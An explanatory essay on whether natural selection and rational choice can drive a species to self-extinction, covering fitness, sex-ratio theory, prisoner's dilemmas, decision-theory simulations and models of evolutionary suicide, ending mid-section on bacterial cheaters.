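# Can selection for rational agents lead a species to self-extinction?

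## What the question asks

Self-extinction is the death of every member of a species because of its members' own traits or choices. Extinction caused by an asteroid strike or a competing species does not count. Biologists, economists and philosophers have modelled how self-extinction could happen, and two processes recur in their models. In natural selection, inherited traits spread when their carriers leave more offspring than their neighbours do. In rational choice, an agent picks the action that best serves its own goals. Both processes operate on individuals, and neither selects for the survival of the species, so a species could conceivably die out through either one or both together.

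### Three readings

The question whether selection for rational agents can end in self-extinction runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that selection can spread an inherited trait that kills off the population. A bigger appetite for a scarce food, for example, helps each carrier compete with its neighbours, but the population dies out once nearly every member has it. This doesn't require reasoning, so it could happen even in bacteria. Models of evolutionary suicide, in which selection among individuals drives a viable population to extinction, bear on this claim.

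A different claim is that each individual does what is best by its own standards, and their choices together kill everyone. This claim does not depend on how the individuals became rational. It covers several arguments: that rational agents all take the same gamble, that they exhaust what they share, that they contribute too little to protection against a common disaster, and that they stop having children. It also covers the practical cases of nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

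The remaining claim is that selection favours agents whose choices kill everyone. It requires more than the other two claims, because selection has to produce rational agents, or agents indifferent to the survival of all, and those agents' choices have to be deadly. Economists have often assumed that selection produces rational agents. Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, for whom human logical ability "was itself the direct outcome of the Darwinian struggle for survival". But in Kuhle's own model, competition eliminates the rational agents because they all make the same bet. Less rational types survive, so the model shows a type of agent dying out, not a species.

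Some writers argue that selection also removes concern for the species. In the essay *Evolving to Extinction*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" whose carrier dies to save the whole species from an extinction event. Carriers and non-carriers benefit equally, but only carriers die, so the gene becomes rarer. If such events keep happening, the gene disappears and the species then goes extinct. The thought experiment assumes that the sacrifice is total and that the carrier's relatives gain no more than anyone else. Kristian Rönn's *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks* also attributes humanity's trouble in coordinating against global dangers to selection, which rewards immediate survival and reproduction over long-term outcomes.

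### Fitness

Fitness is the expected rate at which a type reproduces in a given environment. The rate is expected rather than actual because a well-adapted animal can be unlucky and leave no young. Most philosophers of biology therefore treat fitness as a probabilistic disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* compares it to fragility, since a glass can be fragile and never break.

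In the simplest case, an individual has offspring at rate b and dies at rate d, and its type grows at rate r = b − d. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example b = 0.2 and d = 0.1. The type then grows at rate 0.1 per unit of time, and an average individual leaves b/d = 2 offspring over its life.

When conditions vary, two types with the same average number of offspring can grow at different rates. Suppose one type leaves 2 offspring every year and another alternates between 1 and 3, so that both average 2. After ten years, one ancestor of the steady type has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants, while one of the fluctuating type has 3⁵ = 243. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses this example, gives 512 for the steady type, which is the figure for nine years.) Growth multiplies from year to year, so a single year with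 a multiplier of zero ends a lineage, however good its other years were.

The difference between absolute and relative fitness also matters for questions about extinction. Population geneticists mostly use relative fitness, which only compares types. If a type makes up a share p of the population and has relative fitness w, its share in the next generation is p × w / w̄, where w̄ is the population average. This formula doesn't include the number of individuals. Smith and colleagues point out that such models fix population size from outside, so the population never shrinks, no matter how unfit its members become. Absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring per individual, does show whether a population is shrinking. Suppose type A leaves 0.9 offspring per head and type B leaves 0.8. Type A takes over, but a population made up entirely of A still loses a tenth of its members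 every generation.

Biologists who ask whether a new trait will spread usually calculate its invasion fitness, the long-run growth rate of a rare type in the environment set by the common type. If it is positive, the rare type tends to increase. The calculation leaves out how the environment changes once that type is no longer rare. In *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) mention plants that compete for light. A taller plant gains by shading its neighbours, so height spreads until every plant puts resources into a long stem, which may severely weaken the population.

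Selection can also act on groups. When some competing groups die out while others grow and found new ones, traits that help a group can spread even if they harm their carriers. Elliott Sober, in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, gives the example of a prairie dog that barks when a predator comes near, which helps the group but endangers the barker. Selection among groups can favour barking, while selection among individuals within each group works against it. Which effect is stronger depends on how the population lives and breeds.

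### The sex ratio

The ratio of sons to daughters is an unusually clear example of the conflict, because the arithmetic is simple and biologists have watched it happen. One male can father the young of many females, so a population with few males grows faster where males do little to raise offspring. Yudkowsky compares a group in which every mother has two sons and two daughters with one in which every mother has one son and three daughters. The second group ends up with 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren.

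Selection undoes this advantage. Carl Düsing gave the argument in 1884, and Sober presents it in simplified form. Suppose a generation has m males and f females, who have N offspring in total. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has N/m offspring and the average female N/f. With 20 males, 80 females and 400 offspring, a son gives his parents 20 grandchildren on average and a daughter gives them 5. A mother who bears only sons therefore has four times as many grandchildren as one who bears only daughters, and any inherited tendency to bear sons spreads. The advantage of bearing sons shrinks as males become more common and disappears when the sexes are equal in number. If males outnumber females, daughters bring more grandchildren, and a tendency to bear daughters spreads. The argument does not require monogamy, because it uses only averages.

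The geneticist Ronald Fisher refined this in 1930. Selection equalises the total resources that parents devote to each sex. If a son takes c_m resources to rear and a daughter takes c_f, the process stops when m × c_m = f × c_f, where m and f are the numbers of sons and daughters. The numbers are therefore equal if sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, but there are two sons for every daughter if daughters take twice as much.

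Taylor (2012), in *Sex, evolution and parasitic wasps*, proves that a variant cannot beat the even ratio. Put one unusual female, a proportion x of whose offspring are sons, among 2p females who have sons and daughters in equal number. Up to a constant factor, an ordinary female's fitness exceeds hers by

(2x − 1)² / (2x + 2p).

The top line is a square, so it is zero at x = ½ and positive everywhere else. Taylor calls the even ratio unbeatable rather than optimal. A population's maximum growth is proportional to its number of females, so everyone could probably do better if all mothers had somewhat more daughters. But any mother who then had more sons would gain at once.

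In two experiments, selection moved skewed sex ratios towards equality, though slowly in the one on flies. Carvalho, Sampaio and colleagues (1998), in *An experimental demonstration of Fisher's principle*, bred populations of a fruit fly that carries a natural genetic bias towards daughters. The share of males rose from 16% to 32% in 49 generations, and they estimated that it would take 330 generations, or 29 years, to reach 49%. Conover and Van Voorhees (1990), in *Evolution of a Balanced Sex Ratio by Frequency-Dependent Selection in a Fish*, studied a fish whose sex depends partly on temperature. They kept five populations in constant conditions that at first produced heavily skewed sex ratios, and over five to six years the rarer sex increased until the ratio was balanced.

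*Extraordinary sex ratios* (Hamilton, 1967) describes a well-known exception in parasitic wasps whose young hatch in a host and mate with one another there before flying off to find new hosts. When W mothers share a host, the stable proportion of sons is (W − 1)/2W, which is 25% for two mothers and 37.5% for four, and approaches one half as W grows.

Sober works through a case with two mothers per host. An "Even" mother has 5 sons and 5 daughters, a "Biased" mother has 1 son and 9 daughters, and every daughter goes on to have 10 offspring. Two Even mothers have 100 grandoffspring between them, a mixed pair has 140, and two Biased mothers have 180. If each grandoffspring counts half to its father's line and half to its mother's, the Even mother in the mixed pair has about 83 of the 140 and the Biased mother has about 57. The Biased mother has fewer than her partner but more than the 50 that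 each mother has in an all-Even host, which is how a trait that benefits the group can spread.

In 1966, George Williams proposed using sex ratios to test between group and individual selection. He reported ratios near one in humans, fruit flies and farm animals, and concluded against group selection. Sober objects that the general claim about animals was wrong even on what biologists knew in 1966, and many insects do have strongly female-biased ratios. Individual selection doesn't always prevail, but it does where mating is random across a large population. The even sex ratio it produces slows population growth but doesn't kill anyone, so it takes a further argument to show that such selection could lead to extinction.

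### Rational agents and the prisoner's dilemma

A rational agent picks the action that is best for its goals, given its beliefs. The goals can be selfish or generous. Kuhle uses the term more narrowly, for agents that maximise their own chance of survival.

Rational agents can hinder each other much as mothers do in the sex-ratio case, and the standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. In philosopher Steven Kuhn's version, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold Tanya and Cinque in separate cells after a bank robbery. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. The payoffs below are illustrative. Tanya's comes first, and higher numbers are better.

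| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Tanya confesses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque stays silent, Tanya gets 5 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. If Cinque confesses, Tanya gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Confessing is better for her in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning an action that is best for an agent whatever the others do. She can work this out from her own payoffs, without knowing what Cinque wants. The same is true for Cinque, so both confess and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed silent.

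Both confessing is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Unlike some equilibria, this one is a collective action trap, where each agent's best choice leads to an outcome worse for all than one they could have reached together. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". Only the order of the four payoffs matters. Repeating the game can change the outcome, because players can then reward and punish each other.

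Selection leads to the same outcome without any reasoning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), a large population plays the dilemma in random pairs, and each strategy's share grows in proportion to its relative fitness, by the formula given above. With the payoffs in the table and a share p of cooperators, a cooperator earns 3p on average and a defector 1 + 4p. Defectors always earn more, so the share of cooperators shrinks and the average payoff falls from 3 to 1. The model can't show whether a population of defectors would then die out, because it tracks each strategy's share of the population, not the population's size. In some evolutionary models, however, strategies that no rational agent would play survive.

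Writing "everyone dies" in the bottom right-hand cell also does not make the table a model of rational self-extinction. Suppose that mutual defection kills both players, that they live or die together, and that each cares more about living than about avoiding the burden of cooperating. If both die when only one defects, the defector would have done better to cooperate. If both live, the lone cooperator is better off than under mutual defection. Defection is therefore no longer dominant in either case. A model of rational self-extinction must include a feature this two-player table lacks, such as a disaster that is only probable, or so many players that one more defector hardly changes the odds.

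### Extinction, collapse and slow decline

A collapse is a large fall in numbers or in social organisation that leaves survivors, whereas extinction leaves none. An argument that a species will collapse may therefore fall far short of showing that it will go extinct. Individual deaths do not cause extinction as long as births replace them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a paper on how the risk of human extinction affects behaviour, attributes the difference to timing: "it is the asynchronicity of human deaths that sustains our species". People can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but this hedge doesn't work against an event that kills the children too.

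Slow decline can end in extinction, but only if it continues until no one is left. A population of eight billion that shrank by 1% a year would take about 2,300 years to reach its last member. The causes of the decline would have to keep operating when only a million people remained, then a thousand, then ten, and many causes would not. Suppose the growth rate r depends on the number of individuals N. If r is negative when N is large, because of crowding or competition, and positive when N is small, a large population shrinks until r reaches zero and then stays at that size, which may be very low but is above zero.

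Selection has a similar limit. Parvinen and Dieckmann cite a 2002 mathematical result by Mats Gyllenberg and colleagues that evolutionary suicide cannot occur if the population declines to zero continuously. When the population is near zero, a mutant has almost no competitors. If it cannot maintain its numbers even then, its invasion fitness is negative and it does not spread.

Extinction by such a route therefore needs a sudden drop. One possible cause is the Allee effect, in which individuals benefit from having others of their species nearby, for instance in finding mates, and lose that benefit when numbers fall. The growth rate then turns negative again below some threshold, and a population pushed below it keeps shrinking even if the behaviour that pushed it there stops. A disaster that strikes everyone at once can cause extinction without such a threshold, because numbers never pass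 through a low level at which the cause could weaken. A mechanism that does weaken can still leave so few survivors that one hard winter kills them, but the winter is then part of the explanation.

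## Does natural selection produce rational agents?

### The market-selection argument

Economists have often cited competition to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that the assumption can hold even if managers set prices by habit or guesswork. On his account, a firm that earns much less than it could will eventually lose its market to others, so the firms still in business behave as if they had maximised. Samuelson's remark about human logical ability applies the same idea to the mind. Kuhle's model, where all rational agents take the same gamble, is an exception.

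Even where the argument works, selection acts on behaviour, so a lucky firm can survive as well as a clever one. A firm also only has to outperform its existing rivals, so a wasteful firm can last for decades among firms that waste more. The argument has a more serious problem when each agent's payoff depends on what the others do, because agents that choose the best action for themselves may not belong to the type that grows.

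Biologists similarly predict an animal's traits by asking which traits a rational individual would choose if it wanted as many descendants as possible. Fitness takes the place of utility in the theory of rational choice. Biologists don't assume that the animal has this goal in mind. Even people mostly pursue food, sex, friendship and security, which tended to lead to descendants in the past.

The Hawk-Dove game, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how natural selection can lead animals to behave as rational players would. Two animals contest a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats, while a Dove retreats from a Hawk and shares with another Dove. An injured animal loses C, which is more than V. Selection leads to a population in which a share V/C of the animals play Hawk, because both types then do equally well. Two rational players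 who knew the payoffs would each play Hawk with the same probability, V/C. With V = 2 and C = 4, half the animals play Hawk and the average payoff is 0.5, compared with 1 in a population of only Doves. More generally, every evolutionarily stable strategy (one that a small number of mutants cannot displace) is a Nash equilibrium.

### Where selection and deliberation part

Cooperation is sometimes in an individual's self-interest. Sober, in *Stable Cooperation in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, points out that the question of when it is arises both for deliberate behaviour and for instinctive behaviour produced by selection. The answer can differ between the two. In *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (1998), Sober called biologists' habit of treating organisms as rational choosers the "heuristic of personification". Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive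 Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, state the heuristic as the claim that selection favours a trait if and only if a rational individual seeking to maximise its fitness would choose that trait over the alternatives. Sober's main counterexample is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a rational player defects because defection is dominant, but selection can favour cooperators if they tend to meet one another.

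Suppose two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. Cooperating then costs an agent 3 and gives its partner 6, whatever the partner does. With probability r an agent meets its own type, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population, in which a share p cooperate. A cooperator's partner therefore cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a defector's partner with probability (1 − r)p. The average payoffs are

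cooperator: 1 + 6[r + (1 − r)p]

defector: 4 + 6(1 − r)p.

The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is 6r − 3, where r, the relatedness of partners, is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the chance that a defector's partner does. Cooperators therefore outgrow defectors when r is above one half, however rare or common they are. If cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, the condition becomes rb > c, known as Hamilton's rule after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Early work on the rule defined r by ancestry, which gives one half for full siblings, but kinship is only one possible cause of the correlation between partners' behaviour. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, quotes Hamilton's remark that altruists might equally recognise one another, or carry a gene that also affects where they settle.

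Sober raised a second objection from repeated play. Two rational players who know that a dilemma will last ten rounds, and know each other to be rational, defect from the start. Both will defect in round ten because nothing follows it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the first. Selection may not produce this behavior, because it acts only on types that exist. In a population of agents who cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move, each agent earns 70 over ten rounds with the payoffs above, while an agent who always defects earns 46. An agent who copies for nine rounds and defects in the tenth would earn 73 and could spread, but only after a mutation produced it.

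The first counterexample is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a rational agent reasons by dominance. Sober acknowledged this, and Skyrms made the point precise. When partners meet at random, a biologist calculates a strategy's fitness by weighting each possible partner by its share of the population, much as Leonard Savage calculated expected utility. When like meets like, the biologist must instead weight each partner by the chance of meeting it given one's own strategy. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) uses the same calculation, treating an agent's own act as evidence about everything correlated with it. Selection under correlated pairing therefore favours what an agent following Jeffrey's theory would choose.

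### Selection for goals

Selection acts on the outcomes of behaviour rather than the goals behind it, and an agent that cares about something other than its own payoff may end up with a higher payoff. Suppose one person proposes how to split 10 dollars and another accepts or refuses, and refusal leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts 1 dollar. A responder who hates unfair offers refuses it and loses a dollar. But proposers who can tell that a responder hates unfair offers will offer more, perhaps 4 dollars, so that responder ends up richer. If proposers cannot tell, they make everyone the same offer, and responders who refuse it only lose money.

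*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) works this out for two-person games between randomly matched individuals. Individuals act on their preferences, and the preferences that earn higher actual payoffs spread. If individuals can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. In the dilemma above, agents who want to cooperate only with their own kind get 7 from one another and 4 from defectors, so they can displace a population of defectors. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, and every strict equilibrium (one where anyone who deviates alone does worse) is stable, including mutual defection.

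When agents can only partly observe each other's preferences, the effect depends on how clear the observation is. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, even a small chance of seeing a partner's preferences perfectly can destabilise some strict equilibria. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that an almost uninformative signal does not have this effect, however often agents receive it.

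Alger and Weibull, in *Homo moralis* (2013), find that when agents cannot observe each other's preferences but tend to meet others like themselves, selection favours a mixture of self-interest and a moral goal. They call agents with such preferences *homo moralis*. One extreme is *homo oeconomicus*, who maximises their own payoff, and the other is *homo kantiensis*, who does what would give the best payoff if everyone else did likewise. The stable weight on the moral goal equals the index of assortativity, which measures how strongly like meets like.

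The agent values an action at (1 − r) times its payoff against what the partner actually does, plus r times its payoff if the partner did the same. In the dilemma above, when the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 7 to the agent and defecting is worth 10 − 6r. When the partner defects, cooperating is worth 1 + 6r and defecting is worth 4. The agent therefore cooperates in both cases when r is above one half, which is exactly when cooperators outgrow defectors.

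Biologists more often suppose that organisms act as if maximising inclusive fitness, which Paternotte (2020) describes as probably the most widely believed maximisation claim in evolutionary theory. Okasha and Martens define it as an agent's own payoff plus r times its partner's. They prove that this goal predicts the outcome of selection when costs and benefits add up, as they do here, but not in general. Skyrms gives an example with clones, so r = 1. Two defectors get 2 each, and two cooperators get 3 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. An agent that added its partner's payoff to its own would defect against a cooperator, for a total of 8 rather than 6. But clones always meet their own type, so cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation spreads.

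Okasha and Martens find that the *homo moralis* formula, which the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979, gives the right answer in their model whether or not payoffs are additive. It also works when neither type takes over. With the payoffs of Tanya and Cinque's dilemma (3, 0, 5 and 1), defectors take over if r is below one third, cooperators take over if it is above one half, and the two types coexist in between. At r = 0.4, the population settles at one third cooperators. Agents who follow the formula would also cooperate one third of the time, while agents who maximised inclusive fitness would cooperate about 43% of the time. The result assumes that r stays constant as the population evolves, and Okasha and Martens leave open whether it extends to interactions among more than two individuals.

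### Agents that meet their copies

A well-known weakness of Jeffrey's rule is that it can lead agents to avoid harmless actions. If a gene makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless, an agent who follows the rule gives up smoking because it is evidence of the gene, even though quitting doesn't reduce the risk of cancer. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses this example to introduce two rival theories. Under causal decision theory, an agent compares the effects of its possible actions and holds everything else fixed. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, an agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave one answer or another, wherever that procedure operates. Under either theory, the agent in the example can keep smoking.

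Causal and functional agents choose differently when they knowingly play the dilemma against an exact copy of themselves. A causal agent treats the copy's choice as fixed, finds that defecting gains 3 either way, and defects. The copy does the same, so each gets 4. A functional agent reasons that the same procedure must give the same answer to the same problem, so both will get 7 or both will get 4, and it cooperates. It can also do better by cooperating with an imperfect copy. If the partner's choice matches its own with probability 0.8, cooperating is worth 5.8 and defecting 5.2. The two are equal at a probability of 0.75, where r is 0.75 − 0.25, or one half, as in the earlier calculation.

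Causal theorists can reply that the copy's choice is already out of the agent's control, so the functional agent does well only because it has a better partner. Topper hoped to get past this dispute by letting the two kinds of agent compete. The simulation began with 10,000 agents, split equally among functional agents, unconditional cooperators and defectors. The defectors represented causal agents. In each generation the program paired the agents at random 100 times to play the dilemma with payoffs 7, 1, 10 and 4. Before each game, an agent received a signal of its partner's type that was right 90% of the time. The program then copied 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, removed 1%, favouring low earners, and gave 0.1% a random new type.

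Functional agents cooperated when the signal indicated another functional agent and defected otherwise. They had an expected payoff of 6.8 in the first generation, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators, and came to dominate. They also did well in six more runs with random payoffs that still formed a prisoner's dilemma.

The advantage depends on how accurately agents recognize each other's type. When Topper reduced the signal's accuracy to 0.6 or less, functional agents always defected and spread no faster than causal agents. At about 0.65 they again came to dominate. The payoffs explain this threshold. A functional agent that sees the signal for its own type and cooperates gives up a payoff of 3, and it gains 6 if its partner is functional and has received the same signal. Cooperating therefore raises its expected payoff when the chance that its partner meets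 both conditions exceeds one half. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, that chance is 0.45 at an accuracy of 0.6 and 0.51 at 0.65.

Functional agents can do worse than defectors when they have no signal of their partners' types. Suppose they know only that they make up a share f of the population and that everyone else defects. They get 1 + 6f on average if they all cooperate and 4 if they all defect, so functional decision theory recommends cooperation once f exceeds one half. But defectors then get 4 + 6f, so they spread until f falls back to one half. Topper's conclusion that functional agents never do worse than causal ones holds in the simulated dilemma, where functional agents can cooperate only with partners who seem to be of their own type, but not when they cannot tell their partners apart.

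Functional agents also have trouble spreading when they are rare. In one run causal agents began with a majority of about nine to one, and functional agents still won eventually. However, the functional agents started to cooperate only when the two types were about equally common. Until then they behaved like defectors and had no advantage, so their rise must have come mainly from mutation, which assigned types without regard to payoff. When Topper switched mutation off, the ratio stayed near nine to one. The simulation also leaves out defectors that give off the functional agents' signal. Such a defector would get a payoff of 10 from most functional agents, and selection would favour it.

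Topper's second game replaces the partner with a predictor. An agent sees two boxes, one containing 1,000. The other contains 10,000 only if the predictor expects the agent to leave the 1,000 behind on finding both boxes full. When the predictor was right 99% of the time, functional agents, who leave the 1,000, quickly took over, but their success again depends on being read correctly. In the third game, agents try to guess two-thirds of the average guess and receive no signals. The population settled at about 78% functional and 22% causal agents. This result depends heavily on the programming, because causal agents ignored other causal agents when estimating the average, which Topper concedes makes their behaviour "rather shallow".

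### Which agents selection favours

Selection favours agents who act as if they cared only about their own payoff when partners meet at random and cannot see each other's goals. These conditions suit causal agents. If agents can read each other reliably and cheats are rare, selection can favour those who keep promises, refuse unfair offers or cooperate with their own kind, even when a different act would bring a higher payoff at the time. Functional agents have an advantage in this case. Cooperators can also spread without recognising anyone if they meet each other often enough.

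None of this means that selection tends to favour agents who protect their species. The Frodo gene, for example, fails Hamilton's rule however large the benefit b is, because relatedness r is zero when everyone shares the benefit. An agent may still gain enough from its own contribution to outweigh the effort, but then it is not making a net sacrifice. Cooperation within pairs or families can even harm everyone else, as when hunters who work well together exhaust their prey sooner than hunters who work alone.

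## Evolutionary suicide: selection that destroys its own population

Natural selection usually removes a trait that leaves its carriers with fewer offspring than their neighbours, but it can favour a trait that puts each carrier ahead of its neighbours while making conditions worse for all of them. Charles Darwin's 1859 claim that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself" does not account for this second kind of trait. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane recognised the problem in 1932. In a remark quoted by Parvinen and Dieckmann, he said that selection fits a rare and scattered species to its environment, but that matters are "entirely different" once the species is dense and its members compete.

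Haldane went further in 1939, writing that "it does not pay a species to be too well adapted", because a species that becomes too efficient may destroy its food and starve. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues open *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion* with this passage, and add that Helena Cronin ridiculed it in 1993 as a gesture to socialist ideology. Since 1994, mathematical modellers have found several ways selection could do what Haldane described.

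### A consumer that harvests too well

Parvinen and Dieckmann's model has a consumer and the resource it eats, for instance a grazing animal and a plant. Let N be the density of the resource and C the density of consumers. Without consumers, the resource changes at the rate

dN/dt = N × [aN/(1 + N) − d − d̃N].

The first term in the bracket is the birth rate per head. It is close to zero when the resource is rare and rises towards a as it becomes common, which is an Allee effect. The other two terms are death rates, a constant d and a rate d̃N that rises with crowding. Parvinen and Dieckmann set a = 18, d = 1 and d̃ = 8, which makes the bracket zero at N = 0.125 and at N = 1. Between these densities the resource grows towards 1. Below 0.125 it dies out, even with no consumers.

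Each consumer takes resource at the rate sN, where s is its harvest rate, so the resource loses sNC in total. Consumers turn what they eat into offspring with efficiency e, die at a constant rate m, and die at a further rate m̃C from competition with one another:

dC/dt = C × (esN − m − m̃C).

Here e = 0.9, m = 0.1 and m̃ = 6.

To find out where selection takes the harvest rate, Parvinen and Dieckmann use adaptive dynamics, a method that treats evolution as a series of small replacements. All consumers start with the same s, and the two densities settle down. A few mutants with a slightly different rate s′ then appear. If their invasion fitness is positive they spread, the densities settle again, and the next mutant arrives. In this model the invasion fitness is

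r(s′) = es′N − m − m̃C.

The common type neither grows nor shrinks once densities have settled, so esN = m + m̃C. Substituting this into the formula gives r(s′) = eN(s′ − s), which is positive whenever s′ is larger than s, so a mutant that harvests more always invades. It has the same death rate as the other consumers but gets more food, while the depletion it causes affects them all equally. At s = 3, for example, a mutant with s′ = 3.1 grows at about 0.06 per unit of time.

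Solving the two equations for a population with a single harvest rate gives the following densities.

| Harvest rate s | Resource at stable equilibrium | Consumers at stable equilibrium | Resource at unstable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 4.283 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 5 | none | none | none |

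After a small disturbance, the populations return to the stable equilibrium. A small disturbance from the unstable equilibrium sends them either to the stable one or to extinction. Raising the harvest rate supports more consumers until the rate reaches about 3. Above that, it supports fewer, and the two equilibria move towards each other until they meet and vanish at s = 4.283. Beyond that rate, the two species cannot coexist at steady densities. The resource falls below the density it needs to reproduce, and the consumers starve.

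Selection does not slow down as this point approaches. The formula eN(s′ − s) is still positive at s = 4.283 when s′ > s. A mutant with a lower harvest rate can't rescue the population, because it grows more slowly than the consumers around it whatever the state of the resource.

The result depends on the Allee effect. If the birth rate per head stayed constant, the resource could recover from any density, and ever-higher harvest rates would make both species rarer without eliminating them. The model also assumes that the consumer has only one food and that harvesting doesn't directly reduce its survival or reproduction.

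### Why the end has to be sudden

Consumers are still at about 60% of their peak density when the equilibria meet. According to the 2002 theorem by Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann, evolutionary suicide requires an abrupt collapse like this one rather than a gradual decline.

The same model has another edge at which the consumer population does decline gradually to zero, and the theorem is easy to check there. With the resource at its full density of 1, a consumer needs a harvest rate above 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, to replace itself. Consumers with rates just above this are very rare, so a mutant has almost no competitors. A mutant that harvests a little less than 0.11 fails because it cannot replace itself even in a nearly empty environment, while one that harvests more succeeds. Selection therefore carries the population away from this edge. At s = 4.283, by contrast, the consumers are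 still numerous, and a mutant's success depends on whether it does better than they do.

### Extinction when selection maximises something

Parvinen and Dieckmann show that selection can drive a population to extinction even when it is optimising, which means that it always increases a single measure of fitness. Self-extinction therefore does not require a conflict between rivals.

The same model can produce evolutionary suicide if direct competition between consumers is removed (m̃ = 0). Consumers then affect one another only through the average density of the resource. The type that can live on the least resource displaces all others, so selection raises s and lowers the equilibrium resource density, m/(es). In effect, selection maximises efficiency, and the most efficient consumer may drive its food to extinction.

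In this version, the danger comes from oscillations. The equilibria cannot collide, because only one of them has consumers in it. The resource grows fastest per head at a density of 0.5. If the equilibrium lies above that density, a dip in the resource speeds up its growth and corrects itself, but if it lies below, a dip slows growth and gets worse. Selection pushes the equilibrium below 0.5 once s exceeds 0.222, and the two species begin to boom and crash in turn. At about s = 0.2238, a boom that starts with plenty of resource and few consumers drives the resource down to its threshold of 0.125. With any higher harvest rate, both species die out.

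Their other example needs only one species, with separate generations:

N(next) = s × N² × e^(−N).

In this equation e is the base of natural logarithms and s is the growth rate that evolves. A type with growth rate s₁ always outgrows one with s₂ by the ratio s₁/s₂, whatever the density and however common either type is, so s keeps rising. As it rises, the population's density first settles, then oscillates, then varies chaotically. At s = 19.63 the population goes extinct. The largest possible generation then has a density of about 10.6, and its crowded members leave a next generation of only 0.054, which is exactly the density below which this population can no longer replace itself. A slightly higher s makes the largest generation larger and pushes the next one below that threshold.

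Before a collision of equilibria, the warning sign is that the population declines smoothly for a while. Average population size may not decline this way before the oscillating kind of extinction, where the warning sign is wider fluctuations.

### Running out of females

Selection can also destroy a population through its sex ratio. In mammals, a father's sperm carry either an X chromosome, which gives a daughter, or a Y chromosome, which gives a son. If a gene on the Y makes a male father only sons, they all inherit the gene and father only sons themselves. Genes that spread by biasing which chromosome is passed on are called segregation distorters. *Read the Sequences* describes one in mice but gives no source, so the example is best treated as an illustration.

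Suppose that mating is random, that each female has two surviving offspring, and that there is one carrier for every 1,000 ordinary males. With each mate, an ordinary male has one son and one daughter on average, while a carrier has two sons. The ratio of carriers to ordinary males therefore doubles every generation and reaches one to one after ten. A population that began with a million females has about 412,000 by then, 1,400 after fourteen generations and two after sixteen. Higher fertility only delays extinction. Even if each female could raise 20 offspring, the number of females would start to fall once carriers outnumbered ordinary males by nine to one.

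The theorem about gradual decline covers only traits that change in small steps, so it does not apply to extinction through a distorter. A single mutation changes a male's offspring from half daughters to all sons. Males that carry it have twice as many sons as other males, and they keep this advantage however small the population becomes, as long as there are females to mate with.

Genes on other chromosomes could stop a Y-linked distorter by suppressing it. By Fisher's argument, daughters become very valuable when females are scarce. A gene on the Y gains nothing from this because it never passes through a daughter, but genes on the other chromosomes do gain, so any of them that suppresses the distorter will spread. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, give this suppression as the reason that conflict between sex chromosomes does not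 end in ruin. But a suppressor has to arise in time. In the fruit flies studied by Carvalho and colleagues, selection moved the sex ratio only slowly towards equality, whereas a strong distorter could wipe out a population in under twenty generations.

Local extinction may provide another check. Read the Sequences reports speculation that the mouse distorter stays rare because groups in which it takes over die out. Yudkowsky argues that if mice formed a single breeding population, the gene would spread to all of them and the species would disappear.

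### Extinction in the flask

The best evidence of evolutionary suicide in living things comes from microbes. When cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starve, they gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where some become hardy spores and many of the rest die. Certain mutants make too little of the chemical signals that start this process, so they form few or no spores on their own. When mixed with normal cells, they exploit the others' signals and form more than their share of the spores.

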